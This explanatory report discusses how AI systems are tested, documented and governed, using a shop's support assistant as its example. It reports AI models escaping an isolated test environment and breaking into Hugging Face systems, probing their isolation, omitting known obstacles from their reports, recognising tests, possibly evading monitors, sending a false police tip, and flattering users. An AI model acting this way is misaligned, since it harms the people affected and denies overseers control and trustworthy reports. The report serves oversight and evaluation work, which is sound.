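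A short reporting deadline does not help if the developer is slow to notice the incident. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. California's 24-hour limit starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a company with poor monitoring could take months to find a failure and still report it on time.

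Another weakness of public collections is that nobody can turn their counts into failure rates. Participants in NIST's workshops complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. The entries also vary widely. Number 1,697 in the AI Incident Database concerns a police officer who reportedly misused a licence-plate reader to track a woman, which doesn't help the shop estimate how often AI systems make mistakes.

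Organisations like the shop mostly fall outside the binding schemes, though data protection law may require it to report a disclosure of personal data. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue for independent reporting that also covers openly available models and the agents that people build with them. In October 2026, Singapore's prime minister proposed a voluntary international pilot for reporting failures and near misses, but it has no timetable (EconoTimes, *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports*, 2026). Until such a scheme exists, the shop's best option is probably to use its contract with the supplier, agreeing to report its own failures and requiring the supplier to warn it when other customers report similar ones.

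## Documenting results and known limitations

A supplier warning the shop about a failure needs to specify which version failed and under what conditions, or the shop can't tell whether its own assistant is affected. Test results need the same details, because most people who rely on them, such as the shop's directors, did not see the tests.

### What a report needs to contain

Carro and colleagues break an evaluation down into elements that a report can describe. Some are easy to forget, such as the instructions the graders received and the order in which they saw the outputs. For the shop's test of 500 conversations, a report could have ten entries:

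| Entry | What the shop might write | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| System version | The model, instructions and tools in use on 1 November | Applying the result to a later model |
| Purpose | To decide whether the assistant may pay refunds without approval | Treating the test as a security check |
| Test items | 500 unrelated conversations, picked at random from October's and reworded | Assuming that testers chose easy cases, or hard ones |
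| Prompts and settings | The same as for customers, with a copy of the refund tool that moves no money | Crediting the assistant with the effect of a special prompt |
| Number of runs | One per conversation | Assuming that the assistant is consistent |
| Grader and its error | Staff marked every conversation, and nobody has measured how often they are wrong | Treating the marks as certain |
| Uncertainty | 95% confidence interval for the pass rate: 87% to 92% | Mistaking a one-point gain for progress |
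| Excluded cases | None | Overlooking failures that testers dropped |
| Untested risks | Answers in Portuguese, deliberate attacks | Assuming that somebody looked and found nothing |
| When the result lapses | When the model, instructions, tools or returns policy change, and in the January returns season | Relying on an old result |

The report should say which cases were excluded, or state that none were. Suppose the refund tool had timed out in 20 of the 50 failed conversations, and the testers had dropped those 20 as unfair. The pass rate would have risen from 90% to about 94%. Dropping them might be reasonable, but the report should say how many were dropped and why, and give the pass rate with the dropped cases counted as failures.

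Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected 730 recommendations from 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviewed 12 people who produce or use test results. They distinguish the details a reader needs to repeat a test from those needed to understand it. The shop could describe its prompts and settings precisely enough for a competitor to repeat the test, and still not mention that it had left out Portuguese.

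### Rewriting "90% accurate and safe"

Suppose the shop's marketing team wants to say that the assistant is "90% accurate and safe". The first half is true, although it also means that about 10,000 conversations a month go wrong. The second half names no harm, no rate and no conditions, so no test could prove it right or wrong. The shop could defend this version:

> We tested the assistant on 500 conversations based on October's. It handled 90% correctly (95% confidence interval: 87% to 92%), misstated shop policy in 4% (3% to 6%) and paid a wrong refund in 2% (1% to 4%). It did not disclose one customer's data to another, but this test can only rule out disclosure rates above about 0.6%, so it cannot show that the assistant meets our limit of 0.001%. Staff marked the conversations, and we have not measured how often their marks are wrong. We did not test deliberate attacks or answers in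 Portuguese. The results apply to the model, instructions and tools in use on 1 November. We will repeat the test if any of these or our returns policy changes.

The shop had its weakest evidence on the failure that the word "safe" most strongly ruled out, since 0.6% is about 600 times the shop's limit.

Few people will read a claim this long. A shorter version is fine if it keeps whatever would change the reader's decision. The directors' version could read, "We expect between 1,100 and 3,600 wrong refunds a month. We do not yet know whether the assistant meets our limit on data disclosures."

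Testers who report finding nothing should also say how hard they looked, because "We found no disclosures" can be true after 500 conversations or after 300,000.

### From model cards to system cards

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that accompany a trained model and describe its intended uses, its limitations and its test results for different groups of people. One of their example cards, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, listed separate error rates by age and gender.

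This format suited models that did one job. A general-purpose model has too many uses to list, and the product people use also includes filters and tools. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in 2023, and other developers now use that name for their reports. Terminology still varies, and *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) uses "model report" to cover both model cards and system cards.

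The documents have also grown. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has more than 70 pages, with chapters on health advice, hallucinations and how well people can monitor the model. It includes results from two outside testers, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

Developers now correct their cards after publication. On 22 September, 19 days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of health advice, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. In April, Anthropic (2026) corrected its card for Claude Mythos Preview one day after publication, removing a quotation that came from a different model and fixing its account of an outside group's findings. Both companies list such changes in a dated log. Anyone who copies a score from a card should note the date, because the developer may later revise the score.

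### Three cards from late 2026

Most buyers will read only a card's opening summary. The table compares the summaries of the Astra card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, as relayed in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

| | GPT-6 Astra (3 September) | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1 September) | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (17 November) |
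|---|---|---|---|
| Ability in cybersecurity | First OpenAI model at its "Critical" level | Strongest of any model Anthropic has released | Strongest of any model OpenAI has released |
| Bad news | Harder to monitor by reading its written reasoning | Mixed results on standard safety tests compared with Mythos 5 | More likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work |
| Doubt | The model could evade monitors under adversarial conditions | "Some uncertainty" about its rating for chemical and biological risk | Astra showed more signs of recognising tests |
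| Missing detail | How many flags for misbehaviour lie behind "roughly half as many" as the previous model | What probability a "low" risk of catastrophe stands for | How far resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) fell before OpenAI adjusted the models |

All three summaries include unflattering results, which makes them more useful. They are less useful where they express uncertainty without numbers. Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" and explained that recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. But the summary gives no probability, so readers can't tell whether "low" means 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. Anthropic also reports finding no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but the summary doesn't give the number of attempts alongside that finding.

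OpenAI is more precise in the body of the Astra card. It gives 95% confidence intervals for one set of jailbreak tests and explains that it ran them without the product's other safeguards. It warns that its main safety test consists of cases that earlier models handled badly, so the error rates do not show how often the model fails in ordinary use. It also warns against comparing scores across cards, because graders and test sets change. OpenAI is much vaguer in the section on training data, where it calls the datasets "diverse" without naming any and describes filtering in general terms.

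Readers are most likely to miss a limitation when it is reported far from the result it affects. The GPT-6.2 summary lists scores similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. A separate item reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for plainly reporting weaker jailbreak resistance, but he expects tests to become more misleading over time and so interprets the similar scores as a decline. The scores alone don't establish that conclusion, but a reader who saw only the scores would have no reason to consider it.

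### Test conditions in the AI Security Institute's report

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether three OpenAI models could break into a simulated company network without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

The abstract of the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is only two sentences long, and one of them explains that the testers disabled the models' safeguards, so the results do not reflect performance in public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) and Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, report further conditions:

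| Condition | What it means for a reader |
|---|---|
| Safeguards off | The result shows what the model can do, which may be more than a member of the public could get from it |
| No active defenders | A real security team might notice an attack and stop it |
| A setup error that gave extra access | The task was easier than the institute intended |
| A pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, tested from 10 to 13 November | The released version may behave differently |

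The first three conditions all made success more likely than it would be for an ordinary user attacking a well-defended company. The results are therefore strong evidence of a jump in ability, but a company can't use them to estimate how likely a break-in is. Stating the direction of each error, as in this table, helps readers more than a general warning that "results may vary".

The missing run shows how to handle an excluded case. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) attributes it to an unrelated infrastructure problem. Even if it counts as a failure, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of 12 runs, or 92%, so the exclusion hardly matters.

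The AI Security Institute was similarly careful in a chart from an earlier test. For some models, it averaged 15 runs up to a certain amount of computing but only five beyond it. The caption gives these counts, and a vertical line marks where the number of runs drops. Without the line, a reader might trust the right-hand side of the chart as much as the left.

### How much companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about a leading model and its effects. The average score was 40, down from 58 in the previous edition. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, the two companies disclose nothing about their training data, their models' risks or what they do to reduce those risks.

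Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) used reports on each company as well as published cards. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers prepared the other six, including the one on Anthropic. The fall from 58 to 40 probably overstates how much individual companies' openness declined, because the new edition changed some indicators and added companies. The scores are also for models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4, which newer models have replaced.

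The index measures disclosure, so IBM's score of 95 is not evidence that its model fails less often. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that companies selling to other businesses disclose considerably more, perhaps because business customers ask for it. The shop is also a business customer, so it can ask companies to disclose more.

Reuel and colleagues audited published test results in 2026. They gathered 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and checked which details came with each:

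- 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. The randomness setting was missing from 93.9% and the limit on answer length from 95.6%.
- For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outside party had reported results. The outside parties supplied 16.6% of the basic details on average, and the developers none.
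- Only one party had reported results for 98.2% of all such pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases.

Some of these gaps may come from the database. It collects results from leaderboards and standard testing tools, so it can miss settings that appear only in a developer's own documentation. The audit also found that the typical benchmark had only about three of 28 recommended documentation items, but a low score was almost inevitable because the researchers had matched detailed descriptions to just 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Their 5% threshold doesn't account for chance, which could explain some of the disagreements on small tests.

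Buyers who compare models usually see a leaderboard that leaves out the test settings. They can't tell whether one model beat another because it was better or because its testers allowed longer answers.

### Reasons for withholding details

Developers have some good reasons not to publish everything, and there are partial remedies for each:

| Reason | Partial remedy | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|
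| Later models may train on published questions | Publish a random sample of the questions and keep the rest private | Readers cannot check the private ones |
| Details of a security or biology test could help an attacker | Have an independent body see the details and confirm them | Readers have to trust that body |
| Transcripts contain personal data | Publish rewritten conversations without the personal details | Rewriting may remove whatever caused the failure |
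| Prompts or methods are trade secrets | Describe them in general terms and show the exact wording to an outside tester in confidence | Nobody else can repeat the test exactly |

The sample of questions or transcripts has to be random, because if the shop chose which ten conversations to publish, it would be tempted to choose good ones. Before the test, the shop can also publish a digital fingerprint of its private questions, which is a short code computed from the file. If it releases the questions later, anyone can use the code to check that they are the same ones.

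*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, does not penalise a developer for omitting sensitive information if the developer states that it shared that specific information with an independent party, and that party vouches for it. The developer has to specify what it shared because a general statement such as "We shared our results with experts" could mean that the experts saw only a summary without the omitted detail.

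*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* points out that more detailed reports would let more experts suggest better tests. None of the four reasons for secrecy explains the most common gaps that Reuel and colleagues' audit found. Publishing a limit on answer length would not leak a test question or a customer's address, and would hardly help a competitor. Leaving a setting blank may be legitimate where a supplier doesn't let anyone change it, but the report can state that in a few words.

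### How a limitation reaches the people who need it

A limitation may pass through several documents before it reaches a buyer, and it can disappear at each step. On 9 September, OpenAI expanded the discussion of limitations in the Astra card, adding that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The card's summary of its alignment results now mentions that they are limited because the model may recognise tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a separate page dated 3 September, has the same summary without the sentence about recognising tests. A buyer who read only this page would read that the model is "better aligned" but not why to treat that claim with caution.

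News coverage shortens results further. Constantin's headline about the hacking test gives five hours, the fastest of the 12 runs, while the median was 15.4 hours. The article gives both figures and the test conditions, but many people will see only the headline.

Information about a system's safety is sometimes spread across several documents. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* described the safety measures for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as those in two earlier cards. This avoids repetition, but a reader who wants the full description has to read three documents and work out what has changed.

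Product names can also mislead. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same model with different safeguards. A result for Mythos on a cybersecurity task may therefore be a poor guide to what customers can get from an assistant that runs on Fable.

Plain summaries can help readers understand results. Reuel and colleagues built a website that presents each result in a research view and a simpler one. Where the research view lists missing settings, the simpler view shows the sentence "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." It also gives each benchmark's purpose, main caveat and intended audience. The people they interviewed liked it, but nobody has yet tested whether it leads to better decisions.

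Even when a supplier states a limitation clearly, the shop's developers have to work out what it means for their assistant and add that case to their tests. For example, a supplier's model card might warn that the model sometimes leaves out known obstacles when it reports on its work. In the shop, this could mean that the assistant promises a refund without mentioning that the refund tool failed.

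Different people need different limitations:

| Limitation | Who needs it | How the shop can deliver it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has tested answers in Portuguese | The assistant's developers | Software that passes these conversations to staff |
| The assistant misstates policy in about 4% of conversations | Customers | A link to the written policy beside every policy answer |
| Wrong refunds may cost up to $146,000 a month | The directors | A line in the monthly accounts |
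| The result lapses if the supplier changes the model | Whoever manages the contract | A clause requiring notice, and an alert when the version changes |

The Portuguese rule is the most dependable of these because it works even if everyone who read the report has left the company. Customers gain little from the 4% figure itself, since they can't tell from it whether their own answer is wrong, but they can use the link to check.

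Staff also have to update the report with what they learn. If support staff notice in January that the assistant mishandles unwanted presents, they should add this to the list of limitations with the date. Whoever plans the next test will then know to include such cases.

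## How organisations act on the measurements

The shop's directors have the test report and must decide whether customers may use the assistant. They set three conditions before the test:

| Condition | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate above 85%, including the whole confidence interval | 90% (87% to 92%) | Met |
| Measured rate of wrong refunds no higher than 3% | 2% (1% to 4%) | Met |
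| Data disclosures in at most 1 in 100,000 conversations | None in 500, which rules out only rates above about 0.6% | Unproven |

A manager who wants to launch can truthfully say that the assistant has failed none of the conditions. But a disclosure rate just under 0.6% would mean nearly 600 disclosures a month. The directors should choose a rule for unproven targets before the test. Either the assistant launches unless somebody shows it is unsafe, or it waits until somebody shows it is safe enough. The first rule is reasonable for misstatements of policy, which the shop can usually correct. Nobody can take back a disclosed address, so the second rule suits disclosures better.

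### Four responses to the unproven target

| Choice | Cost | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict access to data, so that the look-up tool returns only the logged-in customer's record | $50,000 a month | One customer's record may contain a note about another, or a stranger may be using the account |
| Add human approval for the 1% of conversations that involve something risky, such as a failed login | $5,000 a month | A disclosure in the other 99% |
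| Test further, with 3,000 trials of risky conversations | $15,000 once | A disclosure in the other 99% |
| Accept the risk in writing | Nothing at first | Up to 600 disclosures a month, at $20,000 each |

Restricting the data is the best place to start. It protects ordinary conversations, which the other two measures don't cover, and it works regardless of what the model sends to the tool. What remains to be checked is then mostly conventional software, which is easier to test. The shop could run the 3,000 trials on the restricted version and have staff approve replies in risky conversations for the first few months. In the meantime, it could release an assistant that answers policy questions but cannot open any orders.

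If the directors accept the risk instead, the document should record who is responsible, the highest rate the tests have not ruled out, the reasons for going ahead and when the acceptance expires. A director who has to sign next to a possible loss of $12 million a month will probably ask again about the look-up tool, although the signature itself doesn't protect customers.

### Staged release and withdrawal

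The shop can limit the damage from a mistake by giving the assistant 5% of conversations, or 5,000, for the first month. If the disclosure rate were really 0.6%, about 30 of those conversations would include a disclosure, and the shop would probably notice some of them. If the rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of no disclosures would be 61%. If the shop notices no disclosures in the first month, it therefore has good evidence against a rate as high as 0.6% but only weak evidence that the assistant meets its target.

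The shop should also decide in advance what would make it withdraw the assistant:

| Event | Immediate response |
|---|---|
| One confirmed disclosure | Switch off the order look-up until staff find the cause |
| Three disclosures in a month | Withdraw the assistant from everything except policy questions |
| More than 385 refunds in a day, with no known reason | Have staff approve each refund |
| An unannounced change of model | Return to the previous version, or to staff, until the new one passes the tests |

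If disclosures happen independently, an assistant that averages the target of one a month has an 8% chance of reaching three in any month. One that averages ten would reach three almost every month. The limit of three therefore distinguishes the two fairly well, although the shop still has to investigate every case.

Any support supervisor on duty should be able to stop the assistant without asking permission, but restarting it should require a director's approval. Stopping too late may do much more harm than a mistaken stop, which wastes some staff time. The shop should also keep the previous version working and rehearse switching back to it.

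### OpenAI's reviews before staff use and release

OpenAI applies a similar process to its models, starting well before release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, covers research, use by OpenAI's staff, and release to customers. According to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI reviews both the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, it may stop training or withhold the release.

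| Stage | Where the model works | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | In an environment isolated from the internet | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | On real tasks, with access to the internet, internal messages and source code | Training the model to behave as intended, automatic filters and monitoring |
| Release | With customers | The same training and filters, plus investigations of misuse |

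The review before staff use matters because a model can do harm without reaching a customer. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, so a review held only before release would not have covered it.

Staff use also produces evidence for the next decision. Before releasing its most capable models, OpenAI reviews the alarms triggered during staff use, and outside groups also test the models. The shop could have its support staff use the assistant to draft replies for two weeks. They know the returns policy and can correct a wrong answer before a customer sees it.

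An incident in September shows how long it can take to act on an alarm. A model in training found a fault in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but it took about two and a half hours to stop the job. The shop's assistant would handle about 350 conversations in that time. OpenAI now has a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That removes the technical delay, but somebody still has to give the order.

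Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. This makes clear who is responsible, but the leaders who can overrule the advisers also have to compete with other companies.

Test results can change the conditions for a release without preventing it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This finding put the model at the framework's "Critical" level, which requires safeguards during development as well as at release. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and released the model in September.

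Several other developers have written policies of this kind. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists what the policies share, including commitments to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before suitable safeguards are ready. The policies also call for testing during training, before release and afterwards.

### Safety cases

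A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them. The author states an overall claim, divides it into smaller claims that would together establish it, and gives evidence for each. For the assistant, the overall claim might be that it discloses data in no more than 1 in 100,000 conversations:

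| Supporting claim | Evidence | Possible objection |
|---|---|---|
| The look-up tool returns only the logged-in customer's record | Tests of the tool, including 3,000 attempts to get around it | The testers may have missed a method |
| That record contains nothing about other customers | A search of staff notes for names and addresses | Staff may add new notes tomorrow |
| The person logged in is the customer | Records of stolen accounts | The shop may not hear about every theft |

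The safety case includes the staff notes because its overall claim fails without them. A list of test scores would probably have omitted them. A safety case can still miss a danger that nobody thought of, and its author has a reason to present the evidence favourably, so someone else should try to refute it.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable. OpenAI's documents may therefore be useful to reviewers, but they do not yet meet the standard that "safety case" implies in older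 industries.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how a sycophantic model update passed its review. Scores on fixed tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this. It decided to trust the users' response, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

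The trial with users was a poor check on this fault. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards in training, and OpenAI also used such ratings to judge its trials. If people tend to reward flattery, both the training and the trial would favour it. The shop could make the same mistake by judging the assistant on customer ratings, because a customer who receives a refund they weren't owed will probably rate the assistant highly.

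OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the update had a problem, and that night the company changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the old version. This took about 24 hours, so the quicker change to the instructions was useful.

Since then, OpenAI has promised to treat problems such as hallucination, deception and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when the scores look good and the only evidence is a tester's judgement. Taken literally, this promise could let one tester delay any product, since somebody will usually dislike something about a new version. A workable compromise is to run a specific test when a tester has doubts. If a tester thinks the shop's assistant has become too agreeable, staff could write 100 conversations in which customers insist on refunds they aren't owed,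 and compare how often the old and new versions give in.

OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. It has since concluded that no launch is small. This supports running at least the standard tests after every change, but a shop cannot hold a directors' meeting for every small edit to the assistant's instructions. It could rerun its 500 test conversations after a change of wording, and hold a full review when it changes the model or lets the assistant do something new, such as cancel orders.

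OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's duties under Californian and European law. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It must revise a model's report if further training changes what the model can do, or if connecting the model to new software raises the risk.

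### Banks

US banks have had written guidance on checking statistical models since at least 2011. The Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced the 2011 version with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It recommends "effective challenge", meaning critical examination by people with the expertise to find faults, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made. The GPT-4o testers had the expertise, but their doubts did not stop the release.

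Banks generally validate a model before they first use it. This includes examining its design and assumptions, and comparing its outputs with what happened. If a bank urgently needs to use the model sooner, the regulators recommend telling the people affected about its limitations and adding controls, such as limits on its use or closer monitoring. The shop could similarly limit the assistant to paying refunds of up to $20 by itself while testing continues.

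This guidance doesn't cover the kind of model behind the shop's assistant. The regulators excluded generative AI, which produces text or other content, and AI agents, because both are new and changing quickly. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators won't criticise a bank just for ignoring it, but they can act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

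The OCC's framework of November 2026 partly fills the gap for generative AI and agents. It suggests that examiners classify a system by the possible consequences of a failure, its power to act and the amount of human oversight, rather than by how sophisticated it is. A simple program that can move money may therefore need stricter controls and more independent validation than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By the same reasoning, the shop's refund tool would get closer review than its gift suggestions.

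*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (Morrison Foerster, 2026), a law firm's summary, says that the OCC's framework does not set supervisory expectations for banks. State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks, and *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that their umbrella group has published new questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use. Banks therefore have a fairly clear idea of what examiners may ask about generative AI, but no firm rule on how much testing is enough.

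### Hospitals

Hospitals have a particular reason to test AI systems locally, because their patients, equipment and records differ. Hospitals using Epic's sepsis model, for example, needed very different alert thresholds to catch the same share of cases.

A hospital can test the model with a silent trial, running it on current patients but hiding the alerts from doctors. The hospital then checks which patients triggered an alert and which of them became ill. Since nobody acts on the alerts, they can't change the outcomes used to judge them. A silent trial does not show whether doctors would respond usefully to an alert, so the hospital needs a small live trial afterwards.

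The shop could run the assistant silently while staff answer customers, and compare its refund decisions with theirs. This works best for the first reply, because after that the customer is responding to what the staff member wrote, and the conversation might have gone differently with the assistant.

Many hospitals use predictive models without testing them on local data. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey covering 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, and most of those got models from the supplier of their records software. Of the hospitals that used models, 61% had checked their accuracy on local data and 44% had checked them for bias. Hospitals with higher profit margins and hospitals that built their own models were more likely to run these checks.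 Poorer hospitals that buy a finished product may therefore rely most on the supplier's figures.

These answers predate much of the current use of generative AI in hospitals, and they don't show how thorough the tests were. A quick look at a few dozen records and a six-month trial could both count as a check.

### Who chooses the evaluator

An outside evaluator is not fully independent if the company under test selects it and pays it. An evaluator who reports too many problems may lose the next contract. In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposed a way to weaken this incentive. The federation, a US policy organisation, wants a federal clearinghouse that would:

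1. accredit evaluators who meet minimum standards
2. collect fees from AI companies that choose to take part
3. assign an accredited evaluator to each audit.

A developer could then no longer choose a lenient evaluator. The federation compares this with car crash tests and audits of company accounts, where buyers and investors don't have to trust the company's own assessment. It says that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on tests by companies or evaluators they have selected. That is overstated, since the UK government's AI Security Institute publishes its own findings, though it too needs developers to provide models before release.

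The proposal's reliance on voluntary fees is a weakness, because companies that expect good results have the most reason to join, and those with something to hide can stay out unless large customers or insurers insist on an audit. The federal clearinghouse that accredits and assigns evaluators could also come under political pressure, even if the evaluators themselves are private. The federation argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made US agencies less independent, which is partly why it wants private evaluators to do the testing.

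Developers also object to the cost of outside audits, the access they require and the delay they cause. Safety work is expensive. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI's stricter monitoring during development requires 20% extra computing, though that figure covers the company's own controls, not an outside audit. Even a modest audit fee could matter to a small developer, so a clearinghouse should base its fees on company size and possible harm.

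Access is harder to arrange because evaluators may need to see unreleased models, internal records or a version without safeguards, any of which could leak. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot of one solution, in which four outside groups (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) work in a secure environment at the company. The pilot's rules cover conflicts of interest, disputes and the publication of results. The groups can examine things that ordinary customers never see, but OpenAI chose them, an arrangement that the federation wants to replace.

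The objection about speed is also partly valid. OpenAI published its reports on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra eleven weeks apart, so an audit that took six months would describe a model that had already been replaced. Narrow outside tests can be much faster. The AI Security Institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability in four days. A clearinghouse could require short tests of the most serious risks before each release and examine the developer's general procedures once a year.

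NIST has started a programme that avoids some of these difficulties. Its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), announced in July 2026, tests models on blind data, which are test items their developers have not seen. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reports that NIST will use this data to grade performance in selected areas. Developers cannot train on items they don't have, and NIST can give the same items to each new model without designing a new audit. The items will lose some of their value if developers can submit many versions of a model and keep the one that scores best.

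### Testing a system that the buyer cannot inspect

The shop can't see inside its supplier's model, and most buyers are in the same position. In a 2024 survey of UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46% said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, while 34% said they understood them completely.

A buyer who can't see a model's code can still learn a lot by sending messages to the whole system and checking the responses. A shop, for example, can find out whether the system pays the wrong refunds. The Federal Reserve recognises that suppliers may withhold a model's code, data and methods, but recommends that banks validate the models they buy and compare the results with real outcomes.

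To test for data disclosures, the shop can fill a copy of its order database with invented customers, each with a unique name, address and purchase. Testers log in as one customer and try to obtain another's details. A simple program can search every reply for details that belong to someone else, so the shop can run many thousands of trials without paying staff to read them all. Staff should still read a random sample of the replies, because the program will miss indirect disclosures. For example, if a tester asks whether the neighbours have ordered a pram and the assistant answers "yes", it has revealed a private purchase without printing a name or an address.

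These tests can miss faults that better access might reveal. A model may behave badly only in response to an unusual phrase that no tester tries, and the shop cannot examine the training data to see how the model might have learned to do this.

The shop should use its contract to get what it can't find out by testing. Before signing, it can ask for:

- a test account that runs the same version as the live service
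- notice of changes to the model, and time on the old version to test the new one
- the supplier's own results for similar uses, including what it left untested
- permission to share test results with an outside evaluator
- logs detailed enough to investigate a failure.

A small shop may not be able to negotiate a fixed model version or notice of changes with a large supplier. Without these, it can still buy the model to draft replies for staff to check, but it should not let the model pay refunds by itself.
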